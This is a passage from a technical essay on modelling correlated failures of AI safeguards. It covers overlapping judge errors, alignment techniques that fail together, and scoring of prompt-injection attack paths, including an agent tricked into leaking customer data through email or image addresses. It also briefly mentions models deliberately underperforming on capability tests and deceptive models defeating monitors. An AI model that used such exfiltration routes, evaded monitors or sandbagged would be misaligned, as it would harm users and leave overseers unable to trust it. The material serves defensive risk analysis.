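The miss rate also depends on whether referring an action to a human counts as catching it. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A modeller who uses the lower figure is assuming that a human will review the referred actions and stop them.

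Rules and judges seem to fail almost independently, which is encouraging, but Yang doesn't consider this established. The finding rests on seven joint misses in the pair above, and no attacker adapted to the checks. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The developers had also tuned the rules on part of the test material. The rules missed 53% of cloud-computing actions, which they didn't cover.

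*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on safeguards meant for production use, also supports combining different kinds of check. A probe on the model's activations and a small external classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining two external classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, although all were trained on similar data.

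### Language models that make the same mistakes

Overlap between judges matters because developers increasingly use one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A judge that shares another model's mistake will mark it as correct, so judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

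That 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong. A joint pass rate depends on how often that happens, which the 60% doesn't measure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured joint errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

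Kohli summarises the dependence as an effective number of votes. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, so it doesn't directly give the chance that every judge misses the same attack. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

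Other panels show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges count as 3.5 independent ones, and as 2.9 on a dataset about safety. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers the labelling of online shopping data, errors correlate at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges count as only 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel did better than each individual judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors correlate at 0.77 on average between models from three companies, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

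Researchers give different estimates of how much of this comes from some cases being harder than others. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to difficulty, Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of the correlation. These are shares of different quantities, and the measures of difficulty differ too. Kohli uses disagreement among people, which may be a poor measure of what is hard for language models, while Alotaibi and Ahmed use the success of the same attack on the same model. The cause matters for choosing a better second check, but it doesn't change the joint pass rate on the cases tested.

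### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Nobody can yet test how often alignment techniques would fail together in AI systems far more capable than today's, so Dung and Mai (2025) tried to judge the overlap by argument in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They considered seven techniques and seven *failure modes*, which they define as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. For each pair, they used how the technique works and what earlier research suggests to decide whether the technique was vulnerable to that failure mode.

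In their table, reproduced here with shorter labels, a cross means vulnerable and a question mark means unclear:

| Technique | High cost of safety | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to evaluate | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | | × | × | | × | × | × |
| Training on AI ratings | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
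| Weak-to-strong training (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI) | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate between AIs before a human judge | ? | × | | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering (altering a model's internal representations) | | | × | | | | × |
| Scientist AI (a proposed AI that explains and predicts but has no goals) | × | ? | | ? | | | |
| Iterated amplification (humans split tasks among weaker AIs, then train on the results) | × | | | | | | × |

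Emergent misalignment means that training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Dangerous generalisation means that a system behaves well in training but not in new situations.

The first three techniques are cheap and fit current training methods, but they share almost all their failure modes. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because only dangerous generalisation clearly affects both. That failure mode affects six of the seven techniques, so Dung and Mai consider it one of the most pressing research problems. They also argue that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions.

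They call the analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says that the AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both.

Even a correct table would not give a joint failure rate, because it doesn't show how often each condition occurs or how often a technique then fails. Suppose a condition has a 20% chance of occurring, and two techniques each fail half the time when it does and never otherwise. Each technique then has a 10% chance of failing. The table would show the same two crosses in each of the following cases, but the chance that both techniques fail would differ. It is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% if their failures are independent once the condition has occurred, 10% if they always fail together, and zero if they never fail together.

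## Attackers who change route, and totals over many scenarios

An attacker has to get through every stage of an attack, but if a stage has several routes through it, only one has to work. Controls on alternative routes therefore combine differently from controls on successive stages.

### OR gates and CHOICE gates

Murray and colleagues use two kinds of gate to combine routes. The OR gate suits an attacker who can try all of them, for example by tricking an employee and also exploiting a flaw in a server. If two routes have success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and succeed independently, the attacker fails only if both fail, so

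P(stage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The CHOICE gate suits an attacker who has to commit to one route. In their example, an intruder can send stolen data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but the risk of exposure rules out doing both. If the attacker chooses the routes with probabilities w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, then

P(stage) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Suppose, with invented figures, that two routes each succeed 30% of the time. Each route has its own control, which stops 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded and so lowers the success rate to 3%. What the controls achieve depends on how the attacker uses the routes:

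| Attacker | No control | One route controlled | Both routes controlled | Both, by the multiplication rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries both routes | 51% | 32% | 6% | 20% |
| Picks a route at random | 30% | 16.5% | 3% | 9% |
| Takes the best open route | 30% | 30% | 3% | 30% |

If the attacker tries both routes, one control lowers the success rate from 51% to 32%, which leaves 63% of the risk. With two such controls, the multiplication rule would leave 63% × 63%, or about 40%, of the risk, which is a success rate of 20%. The maximum rule would give a success rate of 32%. The true rate is 6%, because each control closes the route the attacker could use to get around the other.

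In the last row, the most extreme case, either control alone achieves nothing because the attacker takes the other route, but the two together stop nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. A company that tested the controls one at a time against this attacker would find no reason to buy either.

Neither rule therefore applies to controls on parallel routes. A modeller has to apply each pass rate to its own route and then recalculate the gate. With a CHOICE gate, the modeller also has to consider whether the attacker would still choose each route with the same probability.

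The OR formula overstates an attacker's chance of success when routes share a step. Suppose two routes start with the same phishing email, which works half the time, and each then succeeds in 60% of cases. Each route succeeds 30% of the time overall, so the OR formula gives a total of 51%, but the attacker's actual chance is 50% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 42%. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps directly instead of applying the OR formula to whole routes. The arithmetic is the same if half of all attackers succeed 60% of the time on each route and the other half never succeed. Shared causes make it more likely that an attacker completes several stages, but less likely that at least one of several routes works.

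A step that several routes share is also a good place for a control. Stopping 90% of the phishing emails would lower the total from 42% to 4%, whichever route the attacker takes afterwards.

Routes missing from the model matter most once the controls are in place. Bayesian network models often include a "leak" term for unlisted causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Suppose the attacker who tries both routes also has an unlisted third one that works 10% of the time. Without controls, the third route raises the success rate only from 51% to 56%. With both listed routes controlled, it raises the rate from 6% to 15%, so a model that omits it would make the controls look much more effective than they are.

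Leaving out the OR gate altogether causes a similar error. Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of a biological attack have alternative routes, and that giving such a stage a single small probability understates the attacker's chance of success. This is true if the probability describes only one route, but an expert who estimated the whole stage may already have had all the routes in mind.

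### Scores based on the easiest route

Some methods for AI systems replace the gates with simpler scoring rules. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) analyse a healthcare assistant that uses a language model to answer patients and clinicians and can draw on health records. One attack they examine is prompt injection that distorts the assistant's clinical guidance. The attacker must first gain control of the channel that carries prompts to the model and then inject a harmful prompt.

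They score each step with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating software flaws. The score rises if an attacker can work over the network, if the attack is simple, and if it requires no special privileges and no action by a user. A step that is easy in all four respects scores 3.89. Where any one of several routes is enough, they take the highest score, and where every step is necessary, they take the lowest. Their results for prompt injection were as follows:

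| Controls added | Reaching the prompt channel | Injecting the prompt | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| On the easiest route to the channel | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| On all five routes to the channel | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| On the injection only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| On all five routes, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The easiest route to the channel is taking over a user's computer. Protecting the computer lowers the score only from 3.89 to 2.84, because an attacker can still hijack an account or may already be a legitimate user, and both of those routes score 2.84. Protecting any one of the other four routes instead would leave the score at 3.89. The scoring rule thus assumes that an attacker always takes the easiest open route.

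With controls on all five routes, the injection score also falls, although no control acts on the injection. The framework rates the injection as complex if most of the routes leading to it are complex.

In the last row, a human has to approve high-impact actions. This lowers the injection score from 2.22 to 1.62 but leaves the whole path at 1.62, because the score for reaching the channel is already 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi conclude that once one stage is hard enough, further controls on the other add little, and that their framework helps to avoid "double-paying". Human approval is also in the most expensive of their four cost classes. For attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, the score is 1.62 whether controls are applied to the preconditions, the execution or both.

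These results follow from taking the lowest score, so they don't show that the extra controls do little. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of reaching the channel and a 60% chance of injecting a prompt from there. By the chain rule, the chance of doing both is 24%. If human approval lowers the 60% to 40%, that chance falls by a third, to 16%, but the lower of the two numbers is still 40%. CVSS scores are not probabilities, so multiplying them directly would also be wrong, but the example shows that taking the lowest score can miss the effect of a control at another stage.

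Taking the lowest score amounts to applying the maximum rule to successive stages. This is correct only if every attacker who gets through the harder stage also gets through the easier one. A clinician who checks the assistant's advice can catch some injections however the attacker reached the channel, so this score is a poor reason to drop the check. Nagaraja and Bahsi recommend human approval as a last resort for high-impact actions. They leave logging and alerts out of the score because these don't make a single successful attack harder, so the score doesn't measure the benefit of monitoring.

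*MATRA* uses the same rule with coarser ratings of low, moderate and high. Its test case is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands, handle email and exchange messages with its owner on Telegram. A developer who runs a small booking service uses the agent to answer customers, and a malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to leak other customers' personal data. To succeed, the attacker must both manipulate the agent and get the data out. Each step has at least one easy route and the harm would be high, so *MATRA* gives the risk its top score of 9.

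Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access blocks one route for leaking data, but the score stays at 9. The agent can still send data through the email tool, which runs outside the sandbox, or hide it in the address of an image that Telegram fetches automatically. The score falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts whom the agent can email and removes such image addresses from its messages. These controls don't make it any harder for the customer to manipulate the agent.

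*MATRA* recommends considering both the easiest route and the full attack surface, meaning every route that could work. The sandbox shrinks the attack surface without making the easiest route harder. The paper gives no total for the attack surface, but the OR formula shows why one could be useful. If three independent routes each worked 30% of the time, closing one would lower the chance that at least one works from 66% to 51%, while the easiest route would still work 30% of the time. *MATRA* acknowledges that its scores may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. For example, an attacker who tries five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, has a 67% chance of succeeding.

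Another OpenClaw scenario is an accident in which the agent misunderstands a routine request and overwrites booking records. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers that risk from 6 to 3, and there is no attacker to look for a way around the control.

### When attackers respond to defences

Risk analysts have long disagreed about how much this difference between accidents and attackers matters. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods based on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. AI risk models that multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm have the same structure.

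Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises the formula for ignoring correlations between the three factors and for giving risks that don't add up properly. He also argues that guessing the probability of an intelligent opponent's actions, without modelling how the opponent pursues their goals, can give ambiguous or mistaken estimates. He favours two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that does best given the attacker's response to it.

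Correlations can even reverse a ranking of risks. Suppose a warehouse is unguarded on half of all nights, and thieves come on half of all nights. The formula gives a 25% chance of theft on any night, but if the thieves watch the building and come only when it is unguarded, the chance is 50%. A shop where thieves come on 60% of nights and succeed 60% of the time, regardless of the night, has a 36% chance of theft. The formula therefore ranks the shop as the greater risk, even though the warehouse is more likely to be robbed.

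Defenders of the formula replied that every probability depends on what the estimator knows, so attacks are no different in this respect from engineering failures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answer with several small examples. In one, an attacker reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoids those at the top because he expects strong defences there, which makes the ranking wrong.

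Their main example works even if the defender's analysis stays secret. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill 1 million people if it succeeded. The defender can lower that to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker picks the plan with the better odds, which is B, defending only against B gives 60,000 expected deaths and splitting the defences gives 120,000.

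Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. In the 40% of cases where it wouldn't, he switches to A. Defending only against B now leads to 180,000 expected deaths, while splitting leads to 144,000, so splitting becomes the better choice. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the analysis left out what the attacker would know when he chose.

Another of their examples concerns displacement. In invented records, 46% of type A attacks succeed but only 11% of type B attacks, so defending against A looks like the obvious choice. But elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all of the B attacks:

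| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B. If defences against A pushed everyone to B and each group kept its success rate there, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. But the displaced attacks might succeed less often than this, because the elite attackers may have used B only on the 11 occasions when conditions were ideal. Still, the defender can't tell from the totals in the last row whether the risk will rise or fall.

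Ezell, one of the formula's defenders, objected that intelligence analysts do take into account what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take into account information they don't have, and recommended choosing defences that work reasonably well whatever the attacker knows.

### Simulating the attacker's decision

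Adversarial risk analysis models the attacker's choice while still using probabilities. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the analyst takes one side, usually the defender's, and expresses uncertainty about the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources as probability distributions. The computer draws one possible attacker from these distributions and works out which attack would suit that attacker best. It repeats this thousands of times and estimates each attack's probability as the share of draws in which that attack was best. The analyst then chooses the defence with the best expected result.

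Cyber attackers can often observe the defences before they act. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) therefore estimates how the attacker would respond to each possible defence before comparing the defences. Unintentional threats don't need this treatment. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models them as random events, alongside an attacker who decides whether to strike.

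In the earlier example with two routes, suppose the defender has a control on route A and thinks there is a 70% chance that the attacker knows about it. An attacker who knows takes route B, while one who doesn't sees two equally good routes and picks at random. The attacker therefore takes route B in 85% of draws and route A in 15%, and succeeds 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 3% ≈ 26% of the time. The control lowers the attacker's success rate from 30% to about 26%, whereas a model with fixed route choices would show a drop to 16.5%. A modeller therefore needs to recalculate the probabilities in a CHOICE gate whenever the controls change.

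In standard game theory, analysts look for an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Banks and colleagues object that this approach usually assumes each side knows what the other believes, and that it tends to lead to expensive defences because the analysis assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible. Adversarial risk analysis, their alternative, also allows for uncertainty about how the opponent reasons. The opponent might look for an equilibrium, follow a simple habit, or try to outguess a defender he considers naive.

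This answers part of the criticism. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, and they object to skipping that step. They still doubt that a defender can put a single correct probability on each attack. The simulated attackers also come from the defender's own judgement, so the simulation omits anything the attacker knows that the defender has overlooked. It also takes much more work, since the analyst has to specify the attacker's aims and beliefs as well as the defender's. Planning for a range of possibilities avoids the false precision of a single probability but can mean paying for protection against unlikely attacks. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) lets the defender either model an insider's decision or estimate it directly from experience.

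### Adding up scenarios

A modeller can estimate the total expected loss from many scenarios by adding up their individual expected losses. This works however strongly the scenarios depend on each other, as long as the loss in a year with several incidents is the sum of their separate losses. For example, two scenarios that each cost $1 million a year on average cost $2 million a year together, whether they occur in the same years or in different ones.

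The chance of a very bad year does depend on how the scenarios are related. Take ten scenarios that each have a 1% chance of occurring in a given year. They might be independent, or one shared control might fail in 1% of years and cause all ten at once:

| Scenarios occurring in a year | Independent | One shared failure causes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 99% |
| One or two | 9.6% | 0% |
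| Three or more | 0.01% | 1% |
| Average number | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each incident costs $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases. With independent scenarios, losses above $250 million occur about once in 9,000 years. With the shared failure, they occur once in 100 years and total $1 billion each time. A regulator who tolerates losses above $250 million in at most one year in 1,000 would accept the risk from the independent scenarios but not from the shared failure. Years with no incident are also more common with the shared failure, so a long period without incidents is little evidence of how bad the worst year would be.

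A small shared cause can make years with several incidents much more likely. Suppose each of ten scenarios has a 0.9% chance of occurring independently in a given year, and a shared failure that causes all ten has a 0.1% chance. Each scenario still occurs in about 1% of years, and the shared failure accounts for only a tenth of that. But the chance of three or more scenarios occurring in the same year is 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if all ten were independent, and the shared failure causes more than nine-tenths of those years.

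The estimates for different scenarios can also share an error. Murray and colleagues warn that tests may underestimate what an AI model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model deliberately performed below its ability. Such a mistake would make the risk estimates too low in every scenario. Adding up the expected losses wouldn't cancel this error, so the total would also be too low.

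A total also doesn't show how large the individual incidents are. Using illustrative inputs, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, before counting any help that AI gives defenders. They compare this with a $1 billion threshold from Californian law, but the threshold applies to a single incident. About 73% of their total comes from common attacks such as phishing and ordinary malware, which cause many small losses. They acknowledge that the total could be many times $1 billion even if no single incident came close to that amount.

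A modeller can't add representative scenarios up to a total without knowing what each one represents. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios are only a selection, so their sum leaves out an unknown share of the risk. Murray and colleagues say they gave up breadth for the detail needed to make each scenario credible.

### Counting the same loss twice

A sum over scenarios can also be too high, because scenarios often share steps, attackers or victims. Credential theft, for example, is a scenario of its own and also a way to start a ransomware attack. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge such links, but for transparency they add up their scenarios as if they were separate.

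Suppose criminals steal a company's credentials 100 times a year, and each theft costs $50,000 to investigate. Twenty of the thefts lead to ransomware attacks that cost $500,000 each, including the investigation. Adding the two scenarios gives $5 million + $10 million = $15 million. This double-counts the $1 million spent investigating those 20 thefts, so the true total is $14 million.

Anterola and colleagues suggest that a more mature model should use an attack tree and add up the harm from each final outcome, weighted by its probability. In this example, 80 thefts end without ransomware and cost $4 million in total, and 20 end in ransomware and cost $10 million in total, so the correct sum is $14 million. Nagaraja and Bahsi avoid a similar error within a single attack by assigning harm only to the attacker's final goal, not to the steps before it.

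Shared victims cause double counting even when the attacks have no steps in common. Suppose two such attacks could each destroy a business worth $10 million, and each has a 10% chance of doing so this year. Taken separately, the expected losses are $1 million each, or $2 million in total, but the business can be destroyed only once. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%, and the expected loss is $1.9 million. If they always succeed or fail together, the expected loss is $1 million. Expected losses still add if the modeller counts only the extra loss that the second attack causes after the first.

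Counting attackers twice has a similar effect. If the same criminal group appears in both a ransomware scenario and a data theft scenario, with a full year's attempts in each, the model gives it twice as much time as it has. The error also distorts the value of controls. Suppose a new control makes ransomware unprofitable for the group. A model that fixes the number of attempts in each scenario removes the whole ransomware loss from the total, but the group may use the freed time for data theft. If ransomware caused $3 million of losses a year and the same effort put into data theft would cause $2 million, the control saves $1 million a year instead of $3 million.

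## Ways to put dependence into the simulation

If a modeller knows why several stages tend to succeed together, the most direct way to represent this is to add the cause as a separate input.

### A common parent node

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another shows that the first affects the probability of the second. To represent attacker skill, the modeller adds a node for it, draws an arrow from it to every stage that depends on skill, and enters a probability for each of those stages at each skill level. The computer first samples a skill level, then looks up the stage probabilities for that level and multiplies them.

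In the earlier example with equal numbers of skilled and unskilled attackers, half the draws give a 64% chance of success and the other half give 1%. They average to the correct 32.5%, even though the simulation only multiplies probabilities within each draw.

How often the simulation should draw a node's value depends on what the node represents. Suppose 100 attackers try in a year. If they differ in skill, the simulation should draw a skill level for each attacker, and a typical run has 32 or 33 successes. If they are all equally skilled but the modeller doesn't know how skilled, it should draw one level for the whole run. Half of the runs then have about 64 successes and the other half about one. Both methods give the same mean but very different loss exceedance curves.

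Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes, which helps when incident data arrive. For example, seeing an attacker get past the first control raises the probability that the attacker is skilled from 50% to 89%.

Murray and colleagues chose Bayesian networks over plain attack trees partly because attack trees handle shared causes poorly. Making attacker skill the only parent of each stage also keeps the number of estimates manageable. With five stages and two skill levels, the modeller needs 11 probabilities, one for the share of skilled attackers and two for each stage. If every stage could depend on the success or failure of every earlier one, the modeller would need 31 probabilities for five stages and 1,023 for ten.

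The main weakness is that the network's arrows are assumptions, and Touzet and colleagues note that modellers can rarely validate them fully. A network with a node for attacker skill still understates the dependence between stages if it omits something else that affects several of them, such as inside knowledge of the target. The probabilities for each skill level are also hard to estimate, because incident reports often don't show how skilled the attacker was.

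### Copulas

When inputs seem to move together but nobody can name the cause, Murray and colleagues suggest a copula, a function that describes how uncertain quantities vary together, separately from the range and shape of each one's distribution. Sklar's theorem guarantees that any joint distribution can be split this way, so the modeller can keep the experts' distribution for each input and add only the dependence.

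The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the normal distribution. Suppose filter A's pass rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%, filter B's is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 60%, and the modeller sets a correlation of 0.8. In one run, the computer draws two correlated values from a standard normal distribution, say 1.0 and 1.1, which lie at the 84th and 86th percentiles. It then takes the 84th percentile of A's range, which is 26.8%, and the 86th percentile of B's, which is 54.6%, and multiplies them to get a joint pass rate of 14.6% for that run.

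This links the uncertainty about the two pass rates, but it doesn't make the filters miss the same attempts. Even if both rates always fell at the same percentile of their ranges, the average joint pass rate would rise only from 8% to 8.7%, whereas it would be 20% if B stopped nothing that A missed.

To represent overlap, the modeller has to apply the copula to each attempt instead. With pass rates fixed at 20% for filter A and 40% for filter B, the computer draws two linked percentiles per attempt. A misses the attempt if the first is below 20, and B misses it if the second is below 40. If the underlying normal values have a correlation of 0.5, about 14% of attempts get past both filters.

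The correlation between the misses is then only about 0.3, because reducing a normally distributed value to "missed" or "stopped" discards information. A tester who measured 0.3 and entered it directly into the copula would get a joint pass rate of about 11%, which is too low.

### Why the Gaussian copula understates joint extremes

A risk model's results often depend most on rare runs in which every control is unusually weak at once. *Tail dependence* measures how likely this is, using the probability that one input is extreme given that another is, in the limit as the threshold for "extreme" moves further out. For the Gaussian copula, it is zero at any correlation below 1. According to *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012), a paper on systemic risk in finance, extreme events therefore appear to occur independently far enough into the tail.

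The usual alternative is the t-copula. It starts from the same correlated normal values but divides both by one shared random number. When that number happens to be small, both values move far out together. The next table gives the chance that a second input is extreme when the first one is, calculated for a correlation of 0.5 and a t-copula with four degrees of freedom, a setting that makes joint extremes fairly common:

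| Both inputs in their highest | Independent | Gaussian copula | t-copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

*Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that variables with zero tail dependence can still be dependent. At the 1% level, a joint extreme is still 13 times as likely under the Gaussian copula as under independence. At more extreme levels, the probability of one extreme given the other keeps falling towards zero under the Gaussian copula, but levels off at about 25% under the t-copula.

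Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, asked whether the standard measures of tail dependence might miss joint extremes, since they only compare inputs at the same percentile. They proved that these measures already give the highest possible value for the Gaussian copula, and they see this as a further reason to use copulas with more tail dependence. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that critics partly blamed the Gaussian copula for the 2007 financial crisis. It lists other copula families, including the Gumbel, for modelling rare events such as natural disasters.

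Choosing between the Gaussian copula and the t-copula is difficult because they differ most at the extremes, where there are the fewest observations. Among 1,000 joint observations, the first input is in its highest 1% only ten times. The Gaussian copula predicts that the second input will also be in its highest 1% in about one of those ten cases, and the t-copula predicts about three.

SaferAI's modellers left copulas out of their cyber models to keep the calculation simple, transparent and easy to reproduce. They prefer to represent a shared cause as a parent node. Their expert survey also asked about each factor separately, so they would have had to choose the correlations themselves. That makes the omission understandable, but they still made a choice by setting every correlation to zero.

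### Markov chains and a three-stage example

A Markov chain suits stages that happen in order, where the result of one changes the odds at the next. After each stage, the system is in one of a few states, such as working, minor failure or major failure. The computer draws the next state using probabilities that depend on the current one, and adds up the costs along the way.

Suppose three checks run one after another. The first fails 10% of the time. Each later check fails 10% of the time if the one before it worked, but 50% of the time if that one failed. All three then fail in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of runs. The overall failure rates of the three checks are 10%, 14% and 15.6%. Multiplying these rates, as if the checks were independent, would give about 0.2%.

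In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. If attacker skill affects the whole attack, the modeller has to make it part of the state, which multiplies the number of states. Murray and colleagues decided against Markov models because these need many states and data on the probabilities of moving between states are rare.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applied both a Gaussian copula and a Markov chain to an imaginary business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The AI version of each stage usually performs better but has a small chance of a different, supposedly much worse, outcome. For example, picking takes 10 time units on average without AI and 8 with it, except in about 2% of cases, when the time comes from a distribution with a very long tail. Perrier calls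 these distributions "lookalike distributions" because, in the absence of data on AI itself, they come from comparable processes.

| Method | Where the business uses AI | Mean total | 95th percentile | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | Nowhere | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Picking only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula | All three stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | Nowhere | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
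| Markov chain | Picking only | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | All three stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula model, using AI everywhere lowers the 95th percentile but raises the average of the worst 5% of runs. Reporting only the percentile would miss the rare disasters. In the Markov model, using AI everywhere makes every measure worse, which Perrier attributes to correlated failures across the stages.

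The results don't establish that, because Perrier never ran the same stages without the dependence. The AI stages already included the rare failures, which could produce much of the long tail without any correlation. The copula model also adds a forecast error in percent to two durations, so a negative error cancels out a delay. The example is a useful demonstration of the procedure, but it doesn't show how much dependence matters in practice.

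### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often use something much simpler. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each control's failures comes from causes that disable all the controls at once, and the rest are independent. If two controls each fail with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 1% and β = 10%, the common cause contributes 0.1% and the independent failures contribute 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if the controls were independent. Each run of the simulation first draws whether the common cause occurs. If it does, every control fails. Otherwise, the run draws each control's failure separately.

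Nearly all of the joint risk comes from the common cause, so adding more controls of the same kind hardly helps. A third control with the same failure rate lowers the total only from 0.108% to 0.100%, while the multiplication rule would give 0.0001%. A common cause makes less difference when the controls are weaker. If it accounts for a tenth of filter A's misses, the joint pass rate of A and B rises only from 8% to 9%.

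The model needs one extra number, β. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but for AI safeguards they would need tests of several controls on the same attempts. In Yang's tests, the misses of the two language-model judges correspond to a β of about 46%, while those of the pattern-matching rules and one judge correspond to a β of about zero. A value borrowed from industrial equipment could therefore be too high or too low.

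The basic model also has no event that disables just two of three controls, although more elaborate versions do. When there is an attacker, β isn't a fixed property of the controls, because someone who finds a common weakness will use it every time.

### When process engineers may multiply

Layer of protection analysis, the chemical industry method mentioned earlier, deals with dependence before the calculation starts. Engineers may multiply the failure probabilities of safety layers only if each layer can stop the accident by itself and works regardless of what started the accident or whether other layers have failed. This rules out shared sensors, power supplies or operators. Engineers must also be able to check, through tests and records, that each layer performs as well as they assume.

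Suppose a plant's cooling fails once every ten years. An operator responding to an alarm fails to prevent an accident one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. If the two layers are independent, an accident happens once in 10,000 years. If both rely on the same temperature sensor, the engineer counts only the shutdown, the more effective layer, and estimates one accident in 1,000 years. The same maximum rule applies to any pair of layers that fails the conditions for independence.

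The same conditions would exclude some common arrangements in AI. A human approver who sees only the monitoring system's logs is not a separate layer from that system. If an accident starts because a model has learned to deceive, a monitor that is a copy of that model is not independent of the accident's cause.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee independence. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Finding attacks that several controls all miss requires testing the controls together on the same attacks, because a design review can only find the parts they share.

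### Running the model at both limits

Without data on overlap, a modeller can run the simulation under both assumptions, independence and complete overlap, and report both results. In each run, the computer draws the individual pass rates once, then combines them by the multiplication rule and again by the maximum rule, which counts only the most effective control. Because the draws are the same, any difference between the results comes from the rule. If filters A and B have pass rates of 20% and 40%, the combined pass rate is 8% under the multiplication rule and 20% under the maximum rule.

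Plotting two loss exceedance curves, one for each rule, is better than merging them, because a single curve hides how much of the spread comes from the modeller's ignorance. Touzet and colleagues describe risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's ladder of ways to present uncertainty, which has a family of risk curves at the top.

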